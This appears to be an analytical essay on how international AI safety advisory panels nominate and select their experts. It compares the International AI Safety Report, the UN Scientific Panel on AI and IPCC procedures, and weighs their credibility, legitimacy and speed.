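# Expert advisory panels for international AI safety: how members are nominated and what such panels can do

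## Scientific panels and how their seats are filled

An international scientific panel is a group of experts who review the research on a subject and tell governments what researchers have established and where they still disagree. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose members are governments but whose reports are written by scientists. Artificial intelligence has two bodies of this general kind. The older is the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different tasks) that grew out of a British summit in 2023. Its chair is the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Expert Advisory Panel that advises him consists of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The newer body is the Independent International Scientific Panel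 on AI, or UN Panel. The UN General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 after an open call, and Bengio is also one of its two co-chairs. The two bodies found their experts in different ways, and there is disagreement about which way is better.

### What an assessment is

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, defined an assessment as a formal effort to gather selected knowledge and publish it in a form that decision makers can use. "Formal" means that an outsider can tell who took part, who issued the result and what the result is. Publication distinguishes an assessment from private advice to a minister. This definition leaves room for new research, but both AI bodies have a narrower brief, which is to synthesize existing research without running experiments of their own. The UK government's *International Scientific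 Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the founding rules of what became the International AI Safety Report, called for up-to-date syntheses of scientific literature. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the UN Panel, likewise confines it to "synthesizing and analysing existing research".

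The UN Panel has neither a regulator's power to make and enforce binding rules nor an inspectorate's power to check compliance on site. The UN states in its published answers to common questions that the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. Its output is meant to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it could report, say, that a certain safeguard fails in most published tests, but could not tell governments to ban the products that depend on it. Nothing in the resolution lets it demand documents from a company or enter a laboratory, so it relies on companies to volunteer any information they have not made public. States hold their discussions separately, in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting that the same resolution set up. The panel presents its report there, but the Dialogue has no power to regulate either.

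### Nomination, selection and appointment

Filling a seat takes three steps. Nomination puts names forward, selection chooses among them, and appointment formally gives the seat. People often confuse these steps. *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*, Lennon's February 2026 report for the UN's own news service, refers to experts "nominated" to the General Assembly, although the Secretary-General had already selected his 40 and only appointment remained.

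The distinction would matter to a candidate like Inés Pereira, an invented statistician in Montevideo who studies how language models fail in Spanish. Suppose first that a panel accepts nominations only from governments, and that a small group of elected scientific officers chooses among the nominees. Her government can keep her out by not nominating her, but it cannot guarantee her a seat, because the officers may prefer someone else.

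If the panel instead runs an open call, as the UN Panel did, Pereira can apply without her ministry's nomination. Whoever screens the applications decides whether to put her on the list, which an assembly of states can then accept or refuse. If each government names one person for one seat, no one selects among nominees, and a letter from her ministry is enough to seat her.

The number of candidates per seat is a rough guide to whether nominators or selectors have more power over who joins a panel. With one candidate per seat, the nominator decides. The UN Panel drew over 2,600 applications for 40 seats, about 65 per seat, which leaves any single nominator with little influence and the selector with a great deal. Eligibility rules limit the selector's choice to some extent. For the UN Panel, the General Assembly allowed no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation.

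Bodies other than governments can also nominate members. Gottstein and Matz (2007), in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, suggested that leading research institutions propose names and that the state's appointing authority choose from their list. They also thought regulations could exclude legislators and people with close ties to industry.

### Representatives and nominees

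Uruguay's government could send Pereira to a panel as its representative or as a nominee serving in a personal capacity. If she is its representative, the ministry can instruct her beforehand and replace her afterwards, and other delegations will take what she accepts as her government's position. If she serves in a personal capacity, neither the ministry that nominated her nor the university that pays her has a right to tell her what to conclude.

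Gottstein and Matz criticised expert bodies made up of government representatives with relevant expertise, such as the technical advisory bodies of the conventions on climate change and biological diversity. States had no common rules for choosing these representatives, who were not necessarily expected to depart from their government's political stance. Gottstein and Matz saw a lack of transparency and a possible loss of quality and independence. Their argument is legal and institutional, however, and they did not compare the advice of such bodies with that of independent ones.

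A panel member who serves in a personal capacity may still have incentives that affect her independence. If Pereira works at a state institute and hopes for a second term that depends on her ministry's nomination, she has reason to be careful even though nobody instructs her. Rules on conflicts of interest, meaning financial, professional or personal ties that could affect a member's impartiality, address part of this problem. The UN General Assembly requires candidates for the UN Panel to disclose such ties when they are nominated and to keep disclosing them while they serve. Disclosure lets others give a member's arguments less weight, but it does not remove the tie.

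A panel member's title does not always show what the role is, so it is more useful to ask who can instruct the member and what the member's agreement commits anyone to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, calls the members of its Expert Advisory Panel "representatives" whom countries and organisations nominated, but it limits them to technical feedback and does not ask them to endorse any policy.

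### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

A panel without powers affects policy only if governments choose to rely on what it publishes. Most later work on why they do so starts from *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), in which Cash, Clark and colleagues argued that scientific information is more likely to be effective when its users find it credible, legitimate and salient at the same time. Their earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), defines these terms more fully.

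- **Credibility** is whether a user thinks the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy.
- **Legitimacy** is whether a user thinks the process was unbiased and fair, and took account of the values and concerns of the people it affects.
- **Salience**, or relevance to decisions, is whether the information bears on a choice the user actually faces, and arrives in time for it.

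All of these are judgements by an audience, so one government may accept a report that another rejects. Most officials cannot check the science themselves, and Cash and colleagues observed that people in this position judge credibility by proxy, for instance by whether recognised experts took part. They judge legitimacy partly by who took part, who did not, and how the organisers made that choice. A panel's membership therefore affects both its credibility and its legitimacy, and the two can require different members. A specialist whose name reassures other specialists may not make the panel more legitimate in the eyes of a country that has never been represented.

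Failing any one test badly can make an assessment ineffective. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that held little interest for its main audience, the parties to the biodiversity convention, and they largely ignored it. In the IPCC's early years, the organisers prioritised credibility through peer review and careful vetting of participants. Participants from developing countries then began to question the shortage of scientists and perspectives from those countries.

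A step that improves a panel's credibility, relevance or fairness often weakens one of the others. Officials who help set the questions make the answers more relevant, because they know which decisions are coming, but their presence can make the science look distorted by politics. Keeping scientists apart from officials protects credibility but makes the answers less relevant. Adding participants for the sake of fairness can shift the subject away from what a particular audience needed to know. But Cash and colleagues also pointed out that when scientists from developing countries join an assessment dominated by northern scientists, they may supply missing knowledge and so improve all three qualities together. The effect of adding members therefore depends largely on whether they know things the others do not.

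One of their cases, from southwest Nebraska, shows how the balance can work. Farmers and public authorities there all had a stake in an aquifer strained by pumping. Farmers and water managers chose the questions, such as how a cap on pumping would affect the rate of depletion. Scientists from the US Geological Survey did the modelling and kept their own peer review, while the manager of the local water district and a county adviser to farmers carried messages between the groups.

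The US National Academies' *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process* recommends a similar division for assessments of global environmental change. The body that commissions an assessment should help frame its goals and scope, but the assessment loses credibility and legitimacy if people think that body controls the process. Where governments review the draft, the scientists should keep a veto over its scientific content.

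Cash and colleagues built this framework from a literature review, workshops with practitioners and case studies in four areas: water in the Great Plains, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. They measured no effect sizes and wrote that they had yet to find a formula for balancing the criteria, so a designer can use the framework to decide what to look at but not how much weight to give each criterion. It has proved useful outside environmental issues, since *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applied nearly the same tests under the names quality, relevance and legitimacy.

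AI is probably a hard case for it. The National Academies found that assessments of how a natural process works earn trust more easily than assessments of impacts, because weighing impacts means weighing costs and benefits to different people, which is partly a question of values. The UN Panel covers the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, so much of its work is of the harder kind. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) added that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more entangled with national strategic interests. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on estimating AI risks, describes the same tension between shielding an assessment body from political and commercial pressure and keeping the legitimacy of broad participation. The paper treats this as a problem of political design at least as much as a technical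 one.

### From Bletchley to the UN resolution

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the trade report *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*, a "State of the Science" report was first announced there. Its sponsors later renamed it, and 30 countries, the European Union and the UN were to take part in the first edition. The project became the International AI Safety Report.

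A few days earlier, on 26 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had separately convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months. According to the UN, it had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from over 2,000 nominations. They came from government, business, civil society and research, and served in a personal capacity. The Advisory Body's task was to recommend how the world should govern AI, so it was not a scientific panel in the sense used here.

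*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, rested much of its argument on a count of which countries had joined seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley summit's declaration. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Another 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African Group. The count is strong evidence of which governments had taken part in these initiatives. It covers government endorsements and leaves out regional initiatives, so it does not measure how many African or Asian scientists had advised anyone.

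The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended an independent international scientific panel of experts from many disciplines, who would serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. The panel would publish an annual report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks appeared. The body's members also wanted a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year. They did not specify who should choose the panel's experts.

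Governments took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, counted more than ten states that broke the "silence procedure" during the negotiations, under which a draft stands unless someone objects before a deadline. Russia also tried at the last minute to insert a paragraph against UN intervention in states' internal affairs.

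The Compact committed governments to creating a panel, and the detailed terms came later. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls arduous. The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025. The final terms dropped the quarterly digests. They provide for one summary report a year, with thematic briefs where the panel thinks them necessary, and exclude military AI from the panel's mandate.

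### Who should choose

Some would give governments a large part in choosing the experts and setting the scope of the work, while keeping the scientists independent. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) attributes the IPCC's credibility to this combination. Others prefer an independent chair who is responsible for the report, with government nominees as advisers. Supporters of an open call would let any qualified person apply, select candidates for expertise and balance, and finish with a vote of all states. Opponents of a UN panel would leave the choice of experts to institutions outside the UN. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks* describes a compromise between these last two positions, proposed by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford researchers. The UN would build agreement among all governments at its own pace, while a separate body,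 drawing on academic experts, would report faster on extreme risks.

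## The case for nomination by governments, as in the climate panel

Those who want governments to have a large part in choosing experts can point to the IPCC as a working example. Its 195 member states elect the bureau, the small group of officers who run the scientific work, and nominate scientists as possible authors. The bureau then selects the authors without a vote by governments.

### Electing the bureau

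Governments elected the current 34-member bureau at a four-day session in Nairobi in July 2023, according to the IPCC (2023). Under the election rules of the IPCC (2023), only governments can nominate candidates, and a government should not nominate a foreigner without the agreement of that person's own government. Every candidate submits a CV and a form disclosing conflicts of interest. Each delegation has one vote, regardless of its country's size, and the ballot is normally secret. A candidate needs more than half of the valid votes to win, and if nobody gets that, the top two go to a runoff. The 2023 vote for chair went to a runoff, in which Jim Skea of the United Kingdom beat Thelma Krug by 90 votes to 69, as the IPCC reported.

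The chair does not represent a region. The other 33 seats have regional quotas: eight for Europe, seven for Africa, six for Asia, and four each for South America, the South-West Pacific, and North and Central America with the Caribbean. Once a region has filled its quota, its remaining candidates drop off the ballot. The rules also call for one of the two co-chairs of each working group to come from a developing country.

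Governments vote on the chair first and the working groups' vice-chairs last, so early results limit who can still win later. The IISD, which reports on environmental negotiations, noted that each round in Nairobi could change the list of candidates for the next, and that countries nominated and re-nominated candidates to secure their representation. Candidates must have the qualifications set by member governments, but a well-qualified candidate can still lose a post because their region's seats are already full.

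### One author's route to a chapter

Governments decide what a climate panel report will cover before anyone selects its authors. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2018), a scoping meeting of experts drafts an outline, and the member governments then decide whether to commission the report and set its scope. For the Seventh Assessment Report, now in preparation, governments agreed on the outlines, which fix the subject of each chapter, in Hangzhou in February 2025.

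The call for authors ran from early March to 17 April 2025. Each government has a focal point, an office that handles its IPCC business. The focal point is responsible for keeping a list of national experts and, later, gathering the government's comments on drafts (IPCC, 2024). The selection procedures do not specify how a government should choose its nominees. The UK government publicly explained how to apply and encouraged nominations of women, disabled people and members of ethnic minorities, among others.

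Observer organisations, which the IPCC has admitted to its sessions, can also nominate experts, and the bureau may add people it knows through their publications. These routes matter to scientists who are out of favour with their own government. If an AI panel copied the rules, Uruguay's ministry could leave Inés Pereira, the invented statistician from the earlier example, off its list, but it could not stop an international academy from nominating her.

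Emmanuel Nzunda, a lead author of the Seventh Assessment Report, came in by the second route. He was one of 3,771 nominees and was nominated by Future Earth, an international research network. The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. Each group has its own part of the bureau and selects its own authors for three kinds of post. Coordinating lead authors run a chapter, lead authors write it with them, and review editors check that the authors deal properly with comments.

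The selectors have four stated aims for each team: a range of scientific views and expertise, geographical representation, a mixture of newcomers and experienced authors, and gender balance. Geographical representation means at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more. The rules do not weight the aims against one another, but the selectors must report to the governments on how far they met them.

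The IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025) describes how the first working group narrowed 1,019 nominations in stages. Support staff sorted the nominations by expertise. Bureau members then looked for 15 candidates for each chapter and cut these to about nine in a second round. The co-chairs proposed teams, the bureau members commented, and the final selection was made at a two-day meeting in Geneva. Two of the selected experts declined, and the bureau replaced them.

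The second group worked from the whole report down to the chapters. According to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group II* (2025), each bureau member picked 60 names from the full list of 1,541, and the co-chairs built teams from these. Where a team lacked some expertise or members from a region, they went back to the full list. The IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025) records that members of the third group ranked the nominees independently before discussing them, and filled the coordinating posts first.

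All three groups finished by 2 July 2025. The IPCC scheduled the first joint meeting for Nzunda and his fellow authors in Paris that December. Each chapter draft goes first to expert reviewers and then, after revision, to both experts and governments.

IPCC authors are unpaid, as the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies, warned applicants. The work typically takes several months on top of the meetings. In a letter about the new authors, the IPCC asked governments for support and said it could not guarantee travel money for all authors from developing countries. A poorer government that nominates a scientist may therefore have to pay for her to take part.

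### Who was nominated and who was selected

The figures for the last two rounds come mostly from the announcements the IPCC made after selecting the authors (IPCC 2018, 2025).

| | Sixth Assessment Report (2018) | Seventh Assessment Report (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| People nominated | 2,858 | 3,771 |
| People selected | 721 | 664 |
| Nominees per place | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Countries of those selected | 90 | 111 |
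| Women | 33% | 46% |
| From developing countries and economies in transition | 44% | 51% |
| Newcomers | 53% | about 62% |

A later factsheet by the IPCC (2021) gives slightly different totals for the sixth round, 743 authors from about 2,827 nominations, and notes that author numbers can change as people join or resign. The 2025 announcement gave no share of newcomers, so the figure in the table combines the three working groups' counts, which come to 414 of 664. The first two groups count anyone who has never held one of the three posts as new. The third does not define "new" and may have counted differently.

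The selectors can choose a group whose make-up differs considerably from that of the nominees, so a government that nominates many people may still end up with few authors. Across the three working groups for the seventh round, women were 38 per cent of the nominees and 46 per cent of those selected. In the second working group, people from Asia were 23 per cent of the nominees and 13 per cent of the authors, while Africa's share rose from 12 per cent of the nominees to 18 per cent of the authors.

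Nominees who had held one of the posts before were much more likely to be selected than newcomers. In the first working group, 75 of the 174 experienced nominees got a place (43 per cent), compared with 14 per cent of the 845 newcomers. In the second, the rates were 33 and 13 per cent. Former authors may have been stronger candidates, or the selectors may have preferred people they had already worked with, but the totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

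The selectors have almost six nominees per place, which gives them a real choice, though a much narrower one than the UN Panel had with 65 applicants per seat. When a chapter needs a particular specialist from a particular region, they may have only one or two candidates. In those cases, the focal point or observer organisation that nominated them has probably made most of the decision.

### Two variants: biodiversity and ozone

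The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does for biodiversity roughly what the IPCC does for climate. Its member governments choose a bureau balanced among the five UN regions, according to an early IPBES document. The main difference is that organisations other than governments may nominate at most 20 per cent of IPBES authors, and governments must nominate the rest. The IPCC has no such quota. The IPBES rule gives governments more control over the membership but leaves fewer places for scientists whose own governments will not nominate them.

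The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, gives governments a smaller role in expert assessment than the IPCC does. Its parties convene expert panels on the science, on environmental effects, and on technology and economics. The scientific panel's co-chairs assemble the authors for its assessment, and governments do not approve the text line by line as they do with the IPCC's summaries. The parties still have reason to treat the panels as their own, since they convene them and need their findings to make decisions under the treaty.

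### Why governments would find the answers hard to disown

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* argues that government involvement gives the IPCC its credibility. This argument is strongest when a finding is unwelcome. Suppose an IPCC report concludes that a country's main export does more damage than its ministers have admitted. That country could vote on the bureau, help shape the outline, nominate its own scientists, and comment on the draft. Its ministers can still dispute the evidence, but they will find it harder to claim that a small group of foreigners chose the wrong scientists and the wrong question.

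A government whose candidates lost is in much the same position, since it voted under the same rules as everyone else. This is a matter of legitimacy as Cash and colleagues defined it. A report by an eminent but self-appointed group may be just as accurate and still lack legitimacy with governments that had no part in it.

The procedure also involves government officials in the panel's work. The IPCC expects several departments and ministries to take part in a government's review, so officials see the findings before the public does. Nomination also identifies scientists whom a small group of organisers might not know. In spring 2025 the bureau, with local institutions, ran almost 20 regional webinars for possible authors, and the second working group received nominations from 117 countries.

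This argument is about incentives, and there is little direct evidence for it. No one has tested it by comparing two climate panels that differ only in who nominates the authors. The IPCC also has extensive peer review and draws on a mature science, either of which could account for much of its standing.

Taking part also does not bind a government for long. According to the third working group's report, the contract for the American arm of its support unit ended in February 2025. American scientists still took part, and Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from the United States that year, second only to the United Kingdom's 59. The count does not show how many of them were nominated by observer organisations, but these organisations can nominate authors whether or not a government cooperates.

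Of the ways governments take part in the climate panel, nominating experts may do the least to make them feel responsible for the result. The bureau can pass over a government's nominees, and other bodies can nominate too. Electing the bureau and agreeing the outline commit a government more, because those decisions apply to the whole report. A panel that copied only government nomination would leave out much of what the argument depends on.

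### The proposal for a Commission on Frontier AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early and detailed attempt to apply the IPCC model to AI. Its eleven authors, including Yoshua Bengio, worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. The paper describes four possible institutions. The one closest to the IPCC is a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and on ways to manage them. The paper cites the IPCC, IPBES and the Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel as precedents.

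They wanted it because experts disagreed widely, even about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and because that disagreement might grow as the effects of AI grew. Some dangers may call for international action before any harm appears, and governments will struggle to prepare for them without an accepted account of where the technology is heading.

Ho and colleagues wanted the commission's main decision-making bodies to have broad geographical representation and its working groups to consist mostly of scientists, with a clear buffer between the experts and the policymakers representing their states. They suggested that if legitimacy was the chief concern, the commission could have governments approve key documents by consensus, as the IPCC does.

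They also expected the commission to help build up the research it was meant to assess. It could organise conferences, publish research agendas, and write a conceptual framework, like the one IPBES began with, to give researchers from different traditions common terms. The UN Panel's brief does not extend to building up research in this way.

They thought the objective of their proposed commission was worthwhile in most circumstances, but doubted that the commission could build a scientific consensus effectively, especially if it aimed for broad political representation. They added that the pace of change might call for something nimbler, such as expert panels with less formal structure and less political authority. They based these views on precedents in other fields, as they had no AI panel to observe.

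### Where the comparison with climate is weak

#### The age of the science

In a footnote, Ho and colleagues pointed out that a commission on the IPCC model would have experts nominated by states, but no discipline as robust as climate science to protect it from political interests. If a ministry nominates someone with eccentric views on the greenhouse effect, the selectors and co-authors can tell from the literature that the views are eccentric. Respected researchers hold opposite positions on the long-term risks of AI, so a ministry can find a well-qualified person who holds almost any view it favors, and the bureau would have no settled body of results to judge that person against.

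The AI literature also leaves more to the authors' judgement. IPCC authors rely mainly on peer-reviewed and internationally available publications, and must justify using unpublished material. The International AI Safety Report does not require its sources to be peer reviewed, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* points out, and relies on its authors to choose good ones. Who the authors are therefore matters more in AI than in climate science, so the power to nominate them is more valuable to anyone who wants to influence the result. The IPCC's requirement of a range of views would give some protection if the selectors could agree on what the range was.

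#### The role of companies

Climate scientists can get much of their data from public weather stations and satellites. In AI, private companies build the most capable systems and hold most of the records of how people use them. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* notes, for example, that evidence on what people use these systems for remains very sparse, although policymakers need it.

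Companies also employ many of the people whom Ho and colleagues wanted on the commission, experts "who work at the cutting edge of technological development". The IPCC allows authors from industry, but most governments have no leading AI company in their country, and their focal points would probably nominate academics. The few governments that do have one could nominate its staff, who would know things that the other authors could not check. A handful of countries would then supply most of the panel's inside knowledge, even though all had equal rights to nominate. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy would reveal the nominees' company ties but would not spread their knowledge more widely.

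#### The pace of change

Governments elected the present IPCC bureau in July 2023 and agreed on the report outlines 19 months later. The authors had been selected by the summer of 2025. The first of the three main reports should appear in mid-2028 and the final synthesis in late 2029. Ho and colleagues observed that AI models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. At that pace, an AI report on the IPCC's timetable would describe systems that hardly anyone still used.

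Nomination takes up little of the time the IPCC needs to produce a report. The IPCC took less than four months, from the opening of the call for nominations to the last selection meeting, to fill 664 places from 3,771 nominees. Outlining, drafting, review and approval take up most of the rest. A smaller AI panel could let governments nominate its experts and still report every year if it kept the same authors from one report to the next and shortened the other stages.

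An AI panel would start more slowly than these dates suggest, because the IPCC already had focal points, lists of national experts and hundreds of former authors to draw on. Ministries would first have to set up focal points for AI and learn which of their scientists were worth nominating.

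## The case for government advisers beside an independent chair

The International AI Safety Report needed much less preparation because it asked little of governments. Each participating government named one adviser, and Yoshua Bengio, as chair, kept control of the text. By 1 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit, the British government had commissioned Bengio, published the rules and announced 32 advisers. Its press release that day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, said IPCC practice had helped inspire the rules. But they omit the IPCC's main political steps, in which governments meet to elect the chair, agree an outline and approve the result.

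### What an adviser can do

Under the rules published by the UK government, the chair makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording. He appoints a writing group to draft it and senior advisers to guide the writers. The secretariat, an administrative office that the UK government hosts, advises him on the choice of writers, but he need not follow its advice. The other governments have no part in these appointments.

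The government nominees sit on the Expert Advisory Panel, which Bengio chairs and which should meet at least twice during the work on each report. Suppose the Kenyan nominee comments that a draft exaggerates the threat to office jobs. The secretariat collates her comment with the others and coordinates the edits. If another nominee finds the same passage too mild, Bengio and the secretariat try to reconcile the two views, and if they fail, Bengio decides. The panel then receives a near-final version. A nominee who still disagrees can have her view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but under the rules she cannot strike out a sentence, delay publication or call a vote.

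Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process for the second edition. Outside specialists read early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society then received a consolidated draft, and the writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate. At that stage a government's nominee seems to have had much the same standing as a reviewer from OpenAI. The second edition also says that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content. This is slightly at odds with rules that give the chair the final decision, but the two are compatible if the writers normally settle the text among themselves and the chair steps in only when they cannot.

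The rules covered only the two versions of the first report and were to be reviewed before any further report. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page shows a new membership list in July 2025 but no new rules, so it is unclear whether the 2024 rules fully applied to the second edition.

### The dissent from Ireland

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, included the views of advisers who still disagreed with the near-final draft. There were two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, Ireland's research funding agency. He thought the tone was too negative and might lead readers to conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would reduce the report's effect on policymakers. He also wanted later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on information,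 education and democracy, with regulatory as well as technical remedies. He called the neglect of human rights assessments a significant omission.

Bengio was free to accept or ignore these requests. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) made a related criticism, that the first full report's treatment of risk mitigation was mainly technical. The 2026 edition has a section on building societal resilience, but it narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Bengio wrote that this change followed extensive consultation and that the narrower report would complement the work of the UN Panel. On balance, the change went against what Seoighe had asked for.

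One of the 32 advisers dissented. Outsiders cannot tell whether the other 31 agreed, had already got the changes they wanted, or preferred not to object in public, because the rules do not require the secretariat to publish the advisers' comments or the writers' replies.

### Who may nominate

The 2024 rules gave each participant in the Bletchley summit, including the EU, the right to nominate a panel member, and gave the UN a seat as well. By January 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also had a seat, though the published documents give no reason. Under the rules, the panel's membership should be reconsidered after each AI summit. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025, but no country from outside the original group has been added to the published lists.

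Each government chooses its own adviser, and Bengio cannot refuse a nominee. In 2024 he wrote that he had kept private-sector representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but three of his advisers came from companies because their governments had nominated them.

Uruguay is not on the list, so the ministry of Inés Pereira, the invented statistician, could not nominate her. Bengio could still appoint her to the writing group, where she would have more influence on the text than any nominee, but her government would have no part in the appointment.

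### Officials, academics and company staff

Three published lists give the advisers' names and their employers or posts: one in the interim report, one in the first full report (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*), and one in the UK government's membership notice for the report, dated July 2025. The 2026 edition lists only the countries and organisations that nominated someone, and refers readers to a website for the names.

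| | May 2024 | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 30 | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| International organisations | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Officials | 17 | 19 | 19 | names not printed |
| University and research institute staff | 9 | 8 | 7 | names not printed |
| Company staff | 3 | 3 | 2 | names not printed |
| Staff of other bodies | 3 | 3 | 3 | names not printed |
| Vacant seats | 0 | 0 | 2 | names not printed |

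"Officials" here means people in ministries, state agencies, government advisory posts and international organisations. Some hold scientific posts, such as Mona Nemer, the Canadian government's chief science adviser, so the label doesn't indicate how much expertise someone has. The "other bodies" are AI centres in Indonesia and Rwanda and an expert committee in Ukraine. Their ties to government are not clear from the lists. The July 2025 notice gives the Korean nominee the same job title as the Nigerian one, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. He counts as an academic here because the earlier lists describe him as one, at Seoul National University.

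The number of officials rose by two because the OECD gained a seat and one member's description changed, not because governments replaced their academics. That member, Andrea Monti, was Italy's nominee throughout. He appears in the first list under a university and in later ones as a legal expert for a government undersecretary. The number of academics and the number of company staff each fell by one in 2025, when the Australian and Philippine seats fell vacant. Both countries were among the nominators again by February 2026.

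Turnover was low, and every change replaced one official with another. Of the 33 advisers in January 2025, 27 were still in place that July. Britain replaced its first nominee, Angela McLean, with Chris Johnson, another government scientific adviser. Kenya changed its nominee and later went back to the first one. New people took over the OECD, Emirati and American seats in the first half of 2025.

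Because most of its members are officials, the panel is more like a group of well-informed government readers than a committee of researchers. The rules do not specify whether members serve in a personal capacity. The Australian government calls its nominee, a university scientist, "Australia's representative" on its page *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), and a ministry could presumably instruct a nominee from its own staff. This could do only limited harm, because an instructed adviser can only comment.

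### The missing United States

The United States had an adviser on each of the three named lists. Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce held the seat in May 2024 and January 2025, and Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department, held it in July 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) still counted 30 countries in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update published that October. The February 2026 list has the same countries except the United States, which leaves 29, and the chair's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same number. The report's phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is still correct because it includes the EU, the OECD and the UN.

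When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it. He said the US had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. He gave no reason, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment, so it is not known whether American officials objected to something in the report or had some other motive. It is also unclear what signing would have involved, since the published rules contain no step at which a government signs.

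American experts continued to contribute to the report after it lost the American government's support. The writing group for 2026 included people from Stanford, Princeton, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft supplied reviewers. This was possible because the chair, not the American government, had chosen the writers.

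### What the design gains

The most obvious advantage is speed. The interim report came out six months after the summit, whereas the IPCC expects its next main report about five years after its bureau's election. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the interim report was much smaller, and Bengio admitted that the short time had left important issues unaddressed. But much of the difference would remain even if the reports were similar in scope, because no government had to agree to the AI report's outline or text.

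Bengio used this freedom shortly before the first full report was published in January 2025. The writers had stopped work on 5 December, and OpenAI then released early test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than any earlier model's on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note in his own name, in which he explained the results and told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. He also admitted that he had been among the experts who thought one of these results was out of reach. A chair who needed governments to approve such a note would probably have had to publish without it or publish late. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues began to issue short updates between editions because they thought a yearly report could not keep up with the field.

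A second advantage is that readers know who is answerable for a serious error in the report, because the rules give the chair the final say. When many governments have negotiated a sentence, nobody in particular is responsible for it. The disclaimers weaken this advantage a little, since they state that the report does not necessarily represent the chair's views, although he has ultimate responsibility for it. Presumably he vouches for the report as a fair account of the research without agreeing with every line.

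Government advisers read a full draft before publication, so governments also learn what is in the report without being able to stop it. Under the membership notice, the advisers are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries. An official may do that better than a professor because she already works with the people who need to hear them, though the notice includes no way of checking whether she does so.

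The American refusal is the best evidence so far that the lack of a veto matters. If the report had needed every government's consent, the United States could have delayed it or bargained over the wording. Instead, the report appeared on schedule, before the AI summit in India. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a set of proposals for the UN Panel, would have let an advisory council amend the panel's report and approve the final version, in both cases by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. One hostile government could not block a report under that rule, but a large enough group could rewrite it. The paper's reason for accepting that risk was that the power to amend would encourage political buy-in.

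### The guest list, the host and the chair

The Safety Report's greatest weakness is government buy-in. A government that has only commented on a text can easily disown it, as the United States showed. Publicity for the project has tended to obscure how limited the governments' role is. In the press release of February 2024, Bengio said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing", but the rules published the same day gave the writing to people he would choose. Two years later, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced that the panel "backed" the report, although according to the report itself the panel had given only technical feedback.

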